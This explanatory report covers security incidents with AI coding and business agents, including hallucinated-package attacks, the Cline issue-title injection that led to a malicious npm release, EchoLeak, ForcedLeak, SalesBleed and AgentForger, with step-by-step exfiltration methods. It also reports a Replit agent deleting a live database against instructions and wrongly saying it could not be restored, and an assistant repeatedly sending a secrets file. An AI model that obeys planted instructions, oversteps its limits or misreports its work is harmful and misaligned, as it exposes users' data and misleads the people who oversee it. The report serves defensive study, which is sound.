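Developers build software largely from packages, ready-made components that they install by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note the invented names, and publish malicious packages under them. If a developer later gets the same recommendation and installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

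The attack takes little effort because anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews a publisher's first upload. It is also hard to notice, because once an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds instead of failing with an error.

In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often language models name software packages that don't exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked the package names against the registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. They found 205,474 different invented names.

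Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment with the same questions and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Across 199,840 answers, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, depending on the model, which is about the same rate as for the commercial models in the earlier study. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with openly available weights, had a rate of 4.8%. This was worse than either Claude model but close to the Google and OpenAI models, so the earlier study's large gap between open and commercial models did not reappear.

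Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package name. Python was riskier than JavaScript with every model. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' assistants. Churilov suggests that the models learned these names from tutorials that refer to a package informally, or extended a naming pattern too far.

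Attackers seem to have made little use of this so far. Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1%) had become real packages. At least one contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of them. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, which did not noticeably increase registrations. However, the study was only large enough to detect a big effect. The models also recommended at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

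Churilov is an independent researcher, and the paper is a preprint. Earlier versions counted some real packages as invented, and correcting this lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The models also answered without looking anything up, and an agent that can search a registry may do better. However, the method may understate the danger because it counts a name as invented only if no package had that name at the time. It therefore misses cases where a model recommends an existing but malicious lookalike.

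Wrong package names that belong to real packages matter most with small models that companies run on their own computers. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names these models produced already belonged to lookalikes or low-quality placeholder packages on PyPI, so checking that a package exists would not have caught that half.

The risk of invented packages therefore depends on both the model and the information it receives. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, on Python questions. Adding retrieved information to the model's input reduced the average share of invented packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some methods that changed how the model selects its words made the problem worse. Even 11.5% is far too high for automatic installation. A company can avoid most of the risk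 by letting its assistant install packages only from an approved list, though this causes some delay when a developer needs a new one.

### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. Its developers manage the project on GitHub, where anyone can file an issue. On 21 December 2025, they set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to read and respond to each new issue. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) acknowledges that any GitHub user could trigger the agent and that it could run shell commands, which give direct control over a computer's operating system.

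The software around the agent inserted the title of each issue directly into the agent's instructions, so an outsider could use a title to tell the agent to install a package containing the outsider's code. The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this and tested it on a copy of the project. In *Clinejection* (2026), he reports that the agent ran his code in every attempt.

The agent's own permissions on GitHub were modest. It could read the project's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code or publish anything. Khan found that an attacker could nevertheless get from an issue title to a software release:

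1. The attacker files an issue, and the agent runs the attacker's code on the machine that handles new issues.
2. This code fills the project's cache with more than 10 GB of junk. The cache keeps copies of packages so that automated jobs run faster, and GitHub deletes older entries when it is full.
3. The code then stores altered packages under the names that Cline's nightly release job expects.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job loads the altered packages. These run more of the attacker's code and steal the tokens, or digital keys, that Cline uses to publish software.
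5. The attacker uses a token to publish a release. The tokens for nightly test versions also worked for the main product.

Khan reported the flaw privately to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, including by messaging its chief executive, but Cline did not act. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the agent and started replacing its tokens. But it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked its work on an npm management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

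The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials. He told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token, but one still worked. On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The Hacker News (2026) reported that installing this version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without the user's knowledge. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later.

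The attacker probably obtained the token through the issue-reading agent. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and he calls the agent the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an AI-assisted outside investigation, concludes that the attacker noticed Khan's public test before he announced the flaw, then used the same method to steal the tokens. Rizwan confirms that this route existed but does not say how the attacker got the token.

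Cline considers the practical impact low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the release was unchanged. The outside investigation rightly objects to the low severity rating. The release did little harm because the attacker chose a mostly harmless addition, but they could have used the same token to deliver malware to everyone who installed that version.

Several decisions by Cline made the attack possible, and changing any of the early ones would probably have stopped it. An agent that sorts issues needs to read text and perhaps add a label, not run shell commands. A release job does not need to share a cache with a job that strangers can trigger, and a token for test versions should not work for the main product. Cline has since removed the agent, stopped using the cache in its release jobs, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to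 a specific automated job. It also tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working. The final release would not have happened if Cline had run that test in February, or if someone had read Khan's report in January.

### Malicious instruction files

Outside text can also reach a coding agent through files that its users install. The Skill-Inject benchmark tests this with lines planted in "skills". Schmotz and colleagues ran models from late 2025 in the coding tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some lines would be harmful in any setting, such as one that encrypts the user's files, sends the password to an attacker and deletes the originals. Others, such as the backup instruction mentioned earlier, could be legitimate in some companies.

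With no company policy to settle the matter, the agents carried out the ambiguous instructions in from 41% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79% with Gemini 3 Flash. They carried out the obviously harmful ones in from 8.5% of runs with Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate for both types, although it is the smallest of Anthropic's models in the test. Attackers succeed more often if they can try several versions. Across five runs that varied the skill, the task and the position of the harmful line, 83.3% of the obviously harmful instructions worked at least once on Gemini 3 Flash.

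These averages can make a model look safer than it would be against a determined attacker. Claude Opus 4.5 followed only 15.9% of the obviously harmful instructions in this benchmark, but Cline's agent, which used the same model, ran Khan's code every time. Khan had written his instruction for that agent and made it look like a normal part of the job.

Schmotz and colleagues also tested some defences. Adding a policy that prohibited the planted action reduced the attacks' average success rate across three models from 46.8% to 26.1%. When other models screened the skills, they approved 88% to 99% of clean skills and rejected most of those with planted lines. But most of these models also rejected skills whose instructions the company's policy explicitly allowed, and developers may stop using a filter that blocks legitimate tools.

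Attackers did better when they put the harmful action in a separate script, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. Ambiguous attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time this way, compared with 53.8% when the instruction was in the skill itself. A person who approves a skill should read its scripts as well as its instructions. Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating every skill as untrusted, applying least privilege, and requiring authorisation for actions that affect anything outside the agent's workspace.

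### Harm without an attacker

A coding assistant can expose secrets while doing the job it was given. In November 2026, the security company NordLayer described a case its monitoring product had recorded at an unnamed company. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* reports that a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions required the assistant to get an access token from a configuration file, which also contained production passwords and credentials for the company's personnel and business intelligence systems.

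The assistant needed one token, but it read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to the external company that ran the language model. In one session, it was working on a new copy of the project that did not have the file. It then retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share, and exposed more passwords. The assistant eventually reported that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

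The leak kept happening because the assistant did not retain its output from earlier sessions and the project's instructions still pointed to the same file. Correcting the assistant in conversation would have helped only until the session ended. The company needed to change the instructions and keep the access token separate from the other credentials, ideally in a password vault that releases one secret at a time. The token should also have had only the permissions needed to read the proposed changes.

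NordLayer doesn't mention anyone misusing the passwords. The severity of the exposure depends partly on what the model provider stores and who can see it. NordLayer also sells a product that detects such leaks, and nobody outside the company appears to have verified its account. But the events it describes are plausible, since many projects keep several passwords in one file, and a program that reads a file usually reads all of it.

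NordLayer also described an employee who wanted an assistant to read the company's internal documentation. The official connection blocked access, so the employee asked whether a personal access token would work instead, and it did. The employee suggested the workaround, and the assistant made it easier to get around a rule that the employee may not have understood. An approved way to read the documentation would probably prevent more of these workarounds than another block.

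An assistant with permission to change data can do more immediate damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent also told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

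Nobody had attacked the system, and Lemkin had given the agent a clear instruction. But the instruction was only text in the model's input, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent that makes the same mistake during development deletes test data instead of live data. Before using an agent on any other system, a deployer can check whether the agent's account can delete live data and whether someone has recently restored a backup to confirm that it works.

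## Processing email, documents and customer records

Much of the text in an organisation's files comes from outsiders. Sales enquiries, emails and supplier documents are stored in internal systems, where an agent may later read them alongside confidential data. An attacker can plant text in these documents to steal data or make the agent write something false. Most published cases involve theft, and they show how hard it is to close every route by which data can leave, but closing those routes would not prevent falsification.

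### Why storage does not make text trustworthy

Companies keep customer records in customer relationship management (CRM) software, and Salesforce is a leading supplier. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a public website and saves each submission as a "lead", a record of a possible customer. Conference attendees are among those who fill in these forms, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, the form's "Description" field accepts 42,000 characters. That is enough for several thousand words.

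Suppose a stranger fills in the form and puts instructions in the description, and Salesforce saves the lead. A week later, a sales representative asks her agent which new leads to call first. The software around the agent fetches the leads and places each description in the model's input, next to her question. The stranger's text has now reached the agent through an internal query of a table that only staff can open.

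Text written by a stranger looks internal once it is saved in a CRM record. The CRM's login controls who can open the record, not who wrote the text in it. The database stores the text unchanged, including any instructions planted in it, and a virus scanner is unlikely to flag those instructions because they are ordinary sentences.

Storage can even help the attacker. It makes second-order prompt injection possible, in which the representative's agent reads the lead and carries out the planted instructions with her wider access. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of one such attack, describes a planted lead that stays in the table and can take effect each time someone asks about it. Storage can also obscure where the text came from. If the agent summarises the lead in an account note, the note may carry the representative's name, and a filter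 that flags text from web forms would have no basis for flagging it.

Emails and files can also come from outsiders. Anyone can send a message to a mailbox, and a shared drive may hold a supplier's PDF next to the board papers.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and files. On 11 June 2025, the security company Aim Labs published EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack on Copilot in which the victim clicks nothing:

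1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions. The employee does not have to open it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and includes the attacker's email in the model's input.
3. The model follows the planted instructions. It takes confidential text from its input and adds an image to its answer, with the confidential text inside the image's web address.
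4. The employee's screen loads the image automatically, and the request for the image carries the text out.

Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack. The employee still has to ask Copilot a question, but that is ordinary use of the product, so training staff to avoid suspicious links would not have helped.

Microsoft allowed Copilot's answers to load images only from approved domains. The attack got around this by using an address on a trusted Microsoft domain that could forward the request to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

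The image trick was already two years old. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, traces it to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it against Microsoft's Bing. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that the problem was not limited to Microsoft. He described a September 2025 attack on Salesforce as a variant of EchoLeak.

### ForcedLeak and the list of trusted addresses

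In the ForcedLeak attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, Noma Security planted instructions in a Web-to-Lead form and bought an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted.

Noma first tested whether the agent would answer questions unrelated to sales. The researchers asked what colour red and yellow make, and the agent answered correctly (Dataconomy, 2025). Noma treated this as a weakness, because an agent that answers anything may also follow any instruction. But restricting the agent to sales would have given limited protection, because the planted text also asked for the email addresses of other leads, and looking up leads is part of a sales agent's job.

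Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, according to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025). Salesforce fixed it on 8 September, and Noma published its findings on 25 September.

The fix relied on an allowlist called Trusted URLs. According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, a filter checks an agent's answer before Agentforce's chat window displays it and replaces any web address that is not on the list with a placeholder. This keeps the window from loading an image whose address contains stolen data, and it removes links to fake login pages. The filter does not block other ways of getting data out.

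Administrators also need to maintain the list, as the expired domain showed. They can add addresses, including patterns that cover every site under a domain. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that a new entry applies to the company's whole Salesforce system, not just its agents, so an address the marketing team adds for its own pages presumably becomes available to an agent too. PromptArmor warns against patterns that include sites where anyone can upload content, since an attacker could open an account on one. It also advises administrators to block images from a listed domain unless the agent needs to show them.

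An agent that can send email can leak data without using an image. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Capsule Security disclosed prompt injection flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that let attackers take data through public forms. In the Agentforce attack, called PipeLeak, text planted in a lead form made the agent look up customer data and email it out. Claw Times, which relies on other outlets' reporting, adds that Capsule found no limit on how much data the agent would send. Salesforce said that it had fixed the scenario and that agents' email actions now required a person's confirmation by default.

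### SalesBleed

On 24 September 2026, about a year after ForcedLeak, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, another set of attacks on Agentforce. The attacks began with the same public form. The researchers found addresses that the filter failed to recognise, so this time they did not need a domain on the allowlist.

A filter of this kind has to identify the web addresses in an answer, and the browser that displays the answer identifies them again by its own rules. An address that the filter treats as harmless text can therefore still work in the browser. Antipov reports that Salesforce's filter mishandled certain domain endings and special sequences of characters, so the agent could read the Leads and Accounts tables and put the results into an image address that the filter missed.

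Poireault describes the method as DNS-based. Browsers use DNS to find the server behind a domain name. If the name contains stolen text, looking it up can deliver that text to whoever runs the domain, even if the browser never loads a page from it. This may help explain why, in Antipov's account, Agentforce could show the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content when the data had already left. An employee who saw that message would reasonably conclude that the protection had worked.

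Zenity took company names, deal sizes and email addresses in its demonstration. It could have written the planted text to request any other data the agent could access, which in a typical installation includes contacts as well as accounts.

The researchers found a second way to leak data, through the workplace chat service Slack. When someone posts a link, Slack fetches the linked page to build a preview. If an agent posted a link to an attacker's server with stolen data in it, Slack would immediately send that data to the server. This weakness was already known. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), published in July, describes the same leak, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, in a tool that Anthropic had built to connect agents to Slack and had since retired.

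Agentforce could also reply in Slack conversations without the user's approval and without making clear who had prompted it. An outsider could therefore use the company's own agent to send employees a link to a fake login page. Employees have more reason to trust a message on Slack than an email from a stranger.

Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026, and Salesforce fixed them in stages:

- Poireault dates the repair of the address filter to 18 August, and Zenity confirmed it on 19 August.
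- On 20 August Zenity confirmed that Slack messages now identified the person behind them.
- By 21 September it had confirmed the remaining fix, which makes the agent ask for the user's approval before it posts in Slack.

The SalesBleed flaws have no CVE number, and public sources contain no confirmed case of real exploitation, according to the Japanese-language report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026). That is some reassurance, but theft could have gone unnoticed, because a stolen record would have left in a request from an employee's browser or from Slack, and few companies examine those requests closely. A company that used Agentforce with a public form before the fixes could search its old leads for descriptions that are unusually long or addressed to an AI system, since repairing the filter would not have removed them.

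Over the three attacks from ForcedLeak to SalesBleed, Salesforce fixed the list of domains, then email, then the address filter and Slack. These fixes were worthwhile, but all three attacks succeeded at the same first step, getting an agent to read a stranger's text and act on it. Anyone assessing a similar product should therefore ask about every route by which the agent can cause a network request, because link filtering covers only some of them.

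### AgentForger

OpenAI's Workspace Agents let employees build agents inside ChatGPT and connect them to services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive. In 2026 Zenity found that an attacker could create such an agent in an employee's name by getting the employee to click one link. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes the attack, which Zenity called AgentForger.

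The page for building agents accepted a starting prompt as part of its web address. This is a common convenience, since it lets a colleague share a template. But the page did more than put the prompt in the text box. It submitted the prompt automatically, so whoever wrote the link was giving orders as the employee. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker emails a link that looks like a productivity tip. It leads to the real ChatGPT site.
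2. An employee who is logged in clicks it. The builder creates an agent and attaches the services that the employee has already connected. No new permission request appears, because the employee approved those connections earlier.
3. The builder sets every approval requirement to "Never ask", publishes the agent and gives it a schedule.
4. The builder starts the agent in Preview Mode. Despite the name, this runs the agent on the employee's real accounts.
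5. The agent regularly checks the employee's mailbox for messages from the attacker, carries out the tasks in them, and emails back the results.

The Hacker News reports that the agent ran every hour, and The Decoder every five minutes. Both are consistent with Zenity's twelve hourly schedules, each set five minutes after the last.

In Zenity's tests, the agent mapped the organisation's staff and projects, and found a board presentation about planned layoffs and a file with employees' pay. It found a database password in Slack after the attacker presented the search as a data protection exercise. The agent could also write as the employee, and in one test it asked for approval of a $242,500 bank transfer.

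AgentForger resembles an old web attack called cross-site request forgery, in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser perform an action the user did not intend. A forged request normally does one thing, such as changing an email address, but this one created an agent that would keep following instructions after the employee had closed the page.

A prompt injection filter would have had trouble detecting this attack because the first instructions arrived as the employee's own prompt, and the agent was configured to follow the later emails. The approval settings offered no protection because the same prompt could switch them off. A safer builder would let only a person change those settings and would show a prompt from a link before running it.

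Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI confirmed it the next day and fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the web address that carried the prompt. OpenAI also announced that it would discontinue Agent Builder on 30 November. Other products have similar links and schedules. Administrators can check for the same problem by listing all active agents and asking their supposed owners whether they created them.

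### Agents that disclose data when asked

An outsider may not need to plant instructions if an agent hands over confidential data on request. In 2025 Huang and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research tested whether agents do this with *CRMArena-Pro*, a benchmark in which agents work in a simulated company's CRM system. The benchmark includes ordinary sales and service tasks as well as requests that an agent should refuse, such as those for a customer's private details or internal company information.

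By default, the agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality. Instructing them to protect confidential data made them refuse more requests, but often made them worse at their ordinary work. Even without that instruction, the leading agents completed only about 58% of tasks that took a single exchange and about 35% of those that took several.

The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well refuse more often. The trade-off between protecting customer data and being useful is likely to last longer. A sales agent that never reveals a customer's phone number is useless to the person who has to make the call, so whether it should share the number depends on who is asking. The model often cannot verify that from the conversation, but the CRM can check which account is logged in. A company that puts an agent on its public website can give it an account that cannot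 open other customers' records, and then it matters much less whether the model refuses to reveal them.

Agents can also reveal data that nobody requested. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during testing, an assistant called Muse gave out strangers' bank balances in the middle of a chat about fishing. One incident is no basis for estimating how often this happens, and the article promotes Salesforce's own safeguard. But instructing an agent to refuse improper requests would do little to prevent such leaks, because nobody asked for the data.

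### Theft and falsification

The attacks described so far all move data to someone who should not have it. Planted text can also make the agent write false data, such as a different bank account in a supplier's record. This kind of attack can work without any confidential data leaving the company.

Theft and falsification call for different defences:

| | Theft of data | Falsification of output |
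|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Access to private data and a way out | An output that someone will use |
| What limits the damage | What the agent can read and where it can send it | What people and programs do with its output |
| Where evidence may appear | Outgoing requests and messages | A difference between the output and an independent source |
| Effect of an address filter | Closes some routes | None, unless the false output is itself a link |
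| Repair | Nobody can recall a copy, although a company can replace a stolen password | A correction, once someone notices, to the record and everything based on it |

An agent with no internet access, no email and a single task, such as copying figures from PDFs into a form, is a poor target for theft, but a supplier could still try to manipulate it into recording a better test result. A company that has dealt only with theft may overlook this risk and believe that isolating the agent makes it safe.

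One attack can both falsify records and expose customers' messages. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes an attack on Salesforce's older assistant, Einstein, that Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury demonstrated in 2025. He planted harmless-looking support cases in the CRM. When a sales representative asked a routine question about the latest cases, the planted text made the assistant reroute customer contacts through the attacker's domain. The falsified records could then send customers' messages to the attacker without any further use of the assistant.

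### Planted text in compliance documents

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, measured how often planted text changes the documents that manufacturers use to show compliance or plan work. They chose six tasks:

- putting a product's data into a standard digital format
- summarising chemical hazards from a supplier's safety data sheet
- writing maintenance orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes
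- extracting the terms of suppliers' offers
- writing quality inspection reports
- classifying goods for customs

For each task, the researchers used language models to write five realistic documents, which they reviewed and edited by hand. They planted five kinds of instruction, which told the model to override its task, leave information out, replace a true value with a false one, break the required format, or reveal something it should have withheld. They either hid the instruction in the document or added it to the end of the prompt. Five models processed the documents, and a program searched each output for signs that the attack had worked.

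Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded. That average is a poor guide to any particular system, because three of the five models were small, freely available ones against which 83.8% to 89.7% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The paper gives two version numbers for the Claude model, so it is unclear which version the researchers tested.

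The kind of instruction mattered a great deal for these two models:

| Planted instruction | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Override the task | 0% | 30% |
| Break the format | 1% | 46% |
| Reveal information | 2% | 40% |
| Leave information out | 5% | about 63% |
| Replace a true value | 45% | 100% |

(The paper's average for GPT-4o implies the figure of about 63%.)

Claude Sonnet resisted nearly all attacks except those that falsified data. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like ordinary business correspondence. An instruction to ignore all earlier rules is suspicious in any document, but suppliers often have reason to send notes correcting a figure. A model that ignored every such note would also produce wrong records. Help-desk agents face the same difficulty with tickets.

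Falsification was the most successful attack in all six tasks. It worked in 74% of attempts on suppliers' offers and 97% of attempts on maintenance orders. A false value in a maintenance order could lead a technician to service the wrong part or leave a worn one in place.

For a company worried about its suppliers, the relevant figure is the 57.0% success rate of attacks hidden in documents, rather than the 73.2% rate of those added to the prompt, because a supplier normally can't alter the prompt. The search for signs of success may also have counted some failures as successes. In one case, Claude Sonnet ignored an instruction to change a price to one cent and wrote a note warning about it. The note included the false price, so a program that searched only for that price would have counted the attack as successful. If this happened often, the true falsification rate for Claude Sonnet is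 below 45%.

A warning about confidential data can itself expose the data. In another case, Claude Sonnet noticed a confidential reference number in a document and flagged it for review, but copied the number into the flag. A company that automatically forwarded such output would have leaked the number.

A hidden instruction lets a dishonest supplier show the correct value to a human reader and have a different one entered in the database. The supplier could instead type a false figure into its own data sheet, and an extraction system that copies the figure faithfully would not catch the lie. But anyone who reads the sheet can see that figure, and the supplier may have to answer for it. A hidden instruction can also affect information that the supplier did not write. For instance, when an assistant reads several competing offers together, one of them may contain an instruction to leave out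 a rival's lower price.

Watson and colleagues recommend comparing the output with more than one source, so that a false value does not pass into other reports. This works only if the other sources are independent of the supplier's text, such as the purchase order or the company's own measurement, because a second file from the same supplier may contain the same planted line. A person can also compare the finished record with the document as it appears on the page to find any value that differs from the visible one. These checks can also catch errors that models make when nobody has planted anything in the document.

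## Calculating how errors accumulate over repeated processing

Language models also make mistakes in records when nobody is trying to mislead them. How many wrong entries build up depends on how often the model makes mistakes, how many of these a check catches, and how quickly staff find the rest. A simple formula gives a useful first estimate, but it can be far off for long tasks, mainly because the damage tends to be concentrated in a few steps rather than spread evenly across them.

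### The formula for independent errors

Suppose a model performs each step of a task correctly with probability p. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance that it completes n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps correctly and a 37% chance of completing 100.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

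n = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, compared with about 693 at 99.9%. The two models would look almost the same in a test of single steps, but the more accurate one could do tasks ten times as long.

The formula rests on three assumptions:

- The model is equally accurate at every step.
- A mistake at one step does not make a mistake at another step more or less likely.
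- Nobody corrects a mistake, so a single one makes the result wrong.

All of these assumptions can fail in office work. A model that misreads the layout of one supplier's invoices will probably misread it every month, so its mistakes come in clusters. A later step may also expose an earlier mistake, for example when an invoice total doesn't match the purchase order. Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, and their experiments show that accuracy does not stay constant.

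### A worked example with 10,000 records

A company uses an agent to process 10,000 invoices a month. For each one, the agent extracts the supplier's name, reads the amount, finds the purchase order, assigns a cost code and writes the entry. In this example, it makes a mistake in 0.5% of cases at each of the five steps. The rates are invented, but a company can replace them with its own.

1. The chance that a record passes all five steps correctly is 0.995⁵, or about 97.5%. That leaves about 248 wrong records a month.
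2. A check catches 80% of them. About 50 a month get through, or 594 a year.
3. Staff come across some of the remaining errors in the course of other work. Assume that each month they find and correct 5% of all the errors then standing in the records.

Let a be the number of new errors that get through each month, c the share of standing errors that staff correct each month, and S the number of standing errors. Next month's number is S − cS + a. It stops changing when corrections equal new errors, so that cS = a. The steady state is therefore

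S = a / c

With 49.5 new errors a month and a correction rate of 0.05, the stock of errors levels off near 990.

The stock takes almost four years to reach 90% of that level, with about 455 errors after one year and 700 after two. An audit at the end of the first year would therefore find less than half the eventual number of errors. Each error stays in the records for an average of 20 months, which is one divided by the monthly correction rate.

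Under the formula, halving the agent's error rate at every step would roughly halve the stock, as would doubling the rate at which staff find old errors. Catching 90% of errors at the check instead of 80% would have the same effect, because half as many would get through. For many companies, improving the check is probably the cheapest of the three, since they can add a check without changing the model or asking staff to search old records.

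The estimate of 248 wrong records a month assumes that mistakes at the five steps are independent. The total would be 50 if all the mistakes fell on the same difficult invoices, and 250 if no invoice had more than one mistake, so assuming independence gives nearly the worst case.

Whether mistakes on different invoices are independent affects how much the number of wrong records varies from month to month, but not the average. If they are independent, the number will be between about 217 and 279 in most months. Otherwise, the company might have a year of nearly clean months and then one in which a new invoice template causes thousands of errors. The average could still be 248 a month, but a company that plans for that number would not have enough staff to deal with the bad month.

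The weakest assumption is that staff eventually find every kind of error. They tend to find the ones that cause complaints, such as an unpaid supplier, but a wrong cost code may never cause one. If staff never find half of the errors that get through the check, these undetected errors accumulate at about 25 a month, or almost 300 a year, without levelling off.

### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage to documents

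DELEGATE-52, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026, is the largest test of how repeated editing affects documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes 310 test environments built from real documents in 52 fields, including accounting, programming, recipes, subtitles and crystallography. Each environment has a document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the model did not need.

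Each editing task is paired with another that undoes it. For example, the model must split the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it must merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Laban and colleagues call this pair of edits a round trip. Because the original document serves as the correct answer, they do not have to write one for each task.

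Each document went through ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, with each edit starting from the result of the last. After every round trip, a program written for that type of document compared the result with the original and scored it from 0 to 100. For a recipe, the program ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but takes off points for a change to 800 g.

All 19 models damaged the documents. The three best were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, which ended with average scores of 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5. These three lost an average of about 25% of the content, while all 19 models lost an average of about 50%. The programs give more weight to the important parts of a document, so a 25% loss does not mean that exactly a quarter of the lines were wrong.

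Results varied greatly between fields. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models kept the documents practically intact. Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured documents than with ordinary prose. Office records are often structured, but models still made errors with them. In a separate test of single round trips with GPT 5.2, structured records scored 91.5 on average, compared with 95.6 for code and configuration files. Tasks that involved classifying items or splitting and merging files were also somewhat harder than those that changed short pieces of text. Sorting tickets and reorganising customer lists involve these harder tasks.

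Three further experiments tested what makes the damage worse:

- **Document size.** After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens cost about 0.7 points after two edits but 3.6 points after 20.
- **Irrelevant files.** Removing the files that the model did not need raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. After two edits the difference was only 0.4 points, so a short test would have missed most of the effect.
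- **Tools.** Four GPT models could read files, write files and run code instead of returning the whole document as text. They did worse with these tools, by six points on average. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

The result for tools is surprising because a program that changes one line should leave the others unchanged. But the models often wrote out whole files even when they could have run code, and using the tools gave them much more text to process. Laban and colleagues also excluded tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. A company can use ordinary software for edits that simple.

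### Comparing the formula with the results

GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after one round trip. If every round trip preserved 94.3% of what was left, the score after ten would be about 56, but the measured score was 71.5. The table shows the same comparison for four other models.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Extrapolated to ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
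| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |

The extrapolation predicted too low a score for all 19 models. It also did not reliably predict which model would do better. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal after one round trip, but Kimi K2.5 finished nearly 16 points ahead.

One likely reason for the gap is that some documents are more easily damaged than others. Suppose half the documents are never damaged and the other half lose 11.4% of their remaining content in each round trip. The average score after one round trip would again be 94.3, but after ten it would be about 65. The average falls more slowly in later round trips because the fragile documents have less content left to lose, while the others remain intact.

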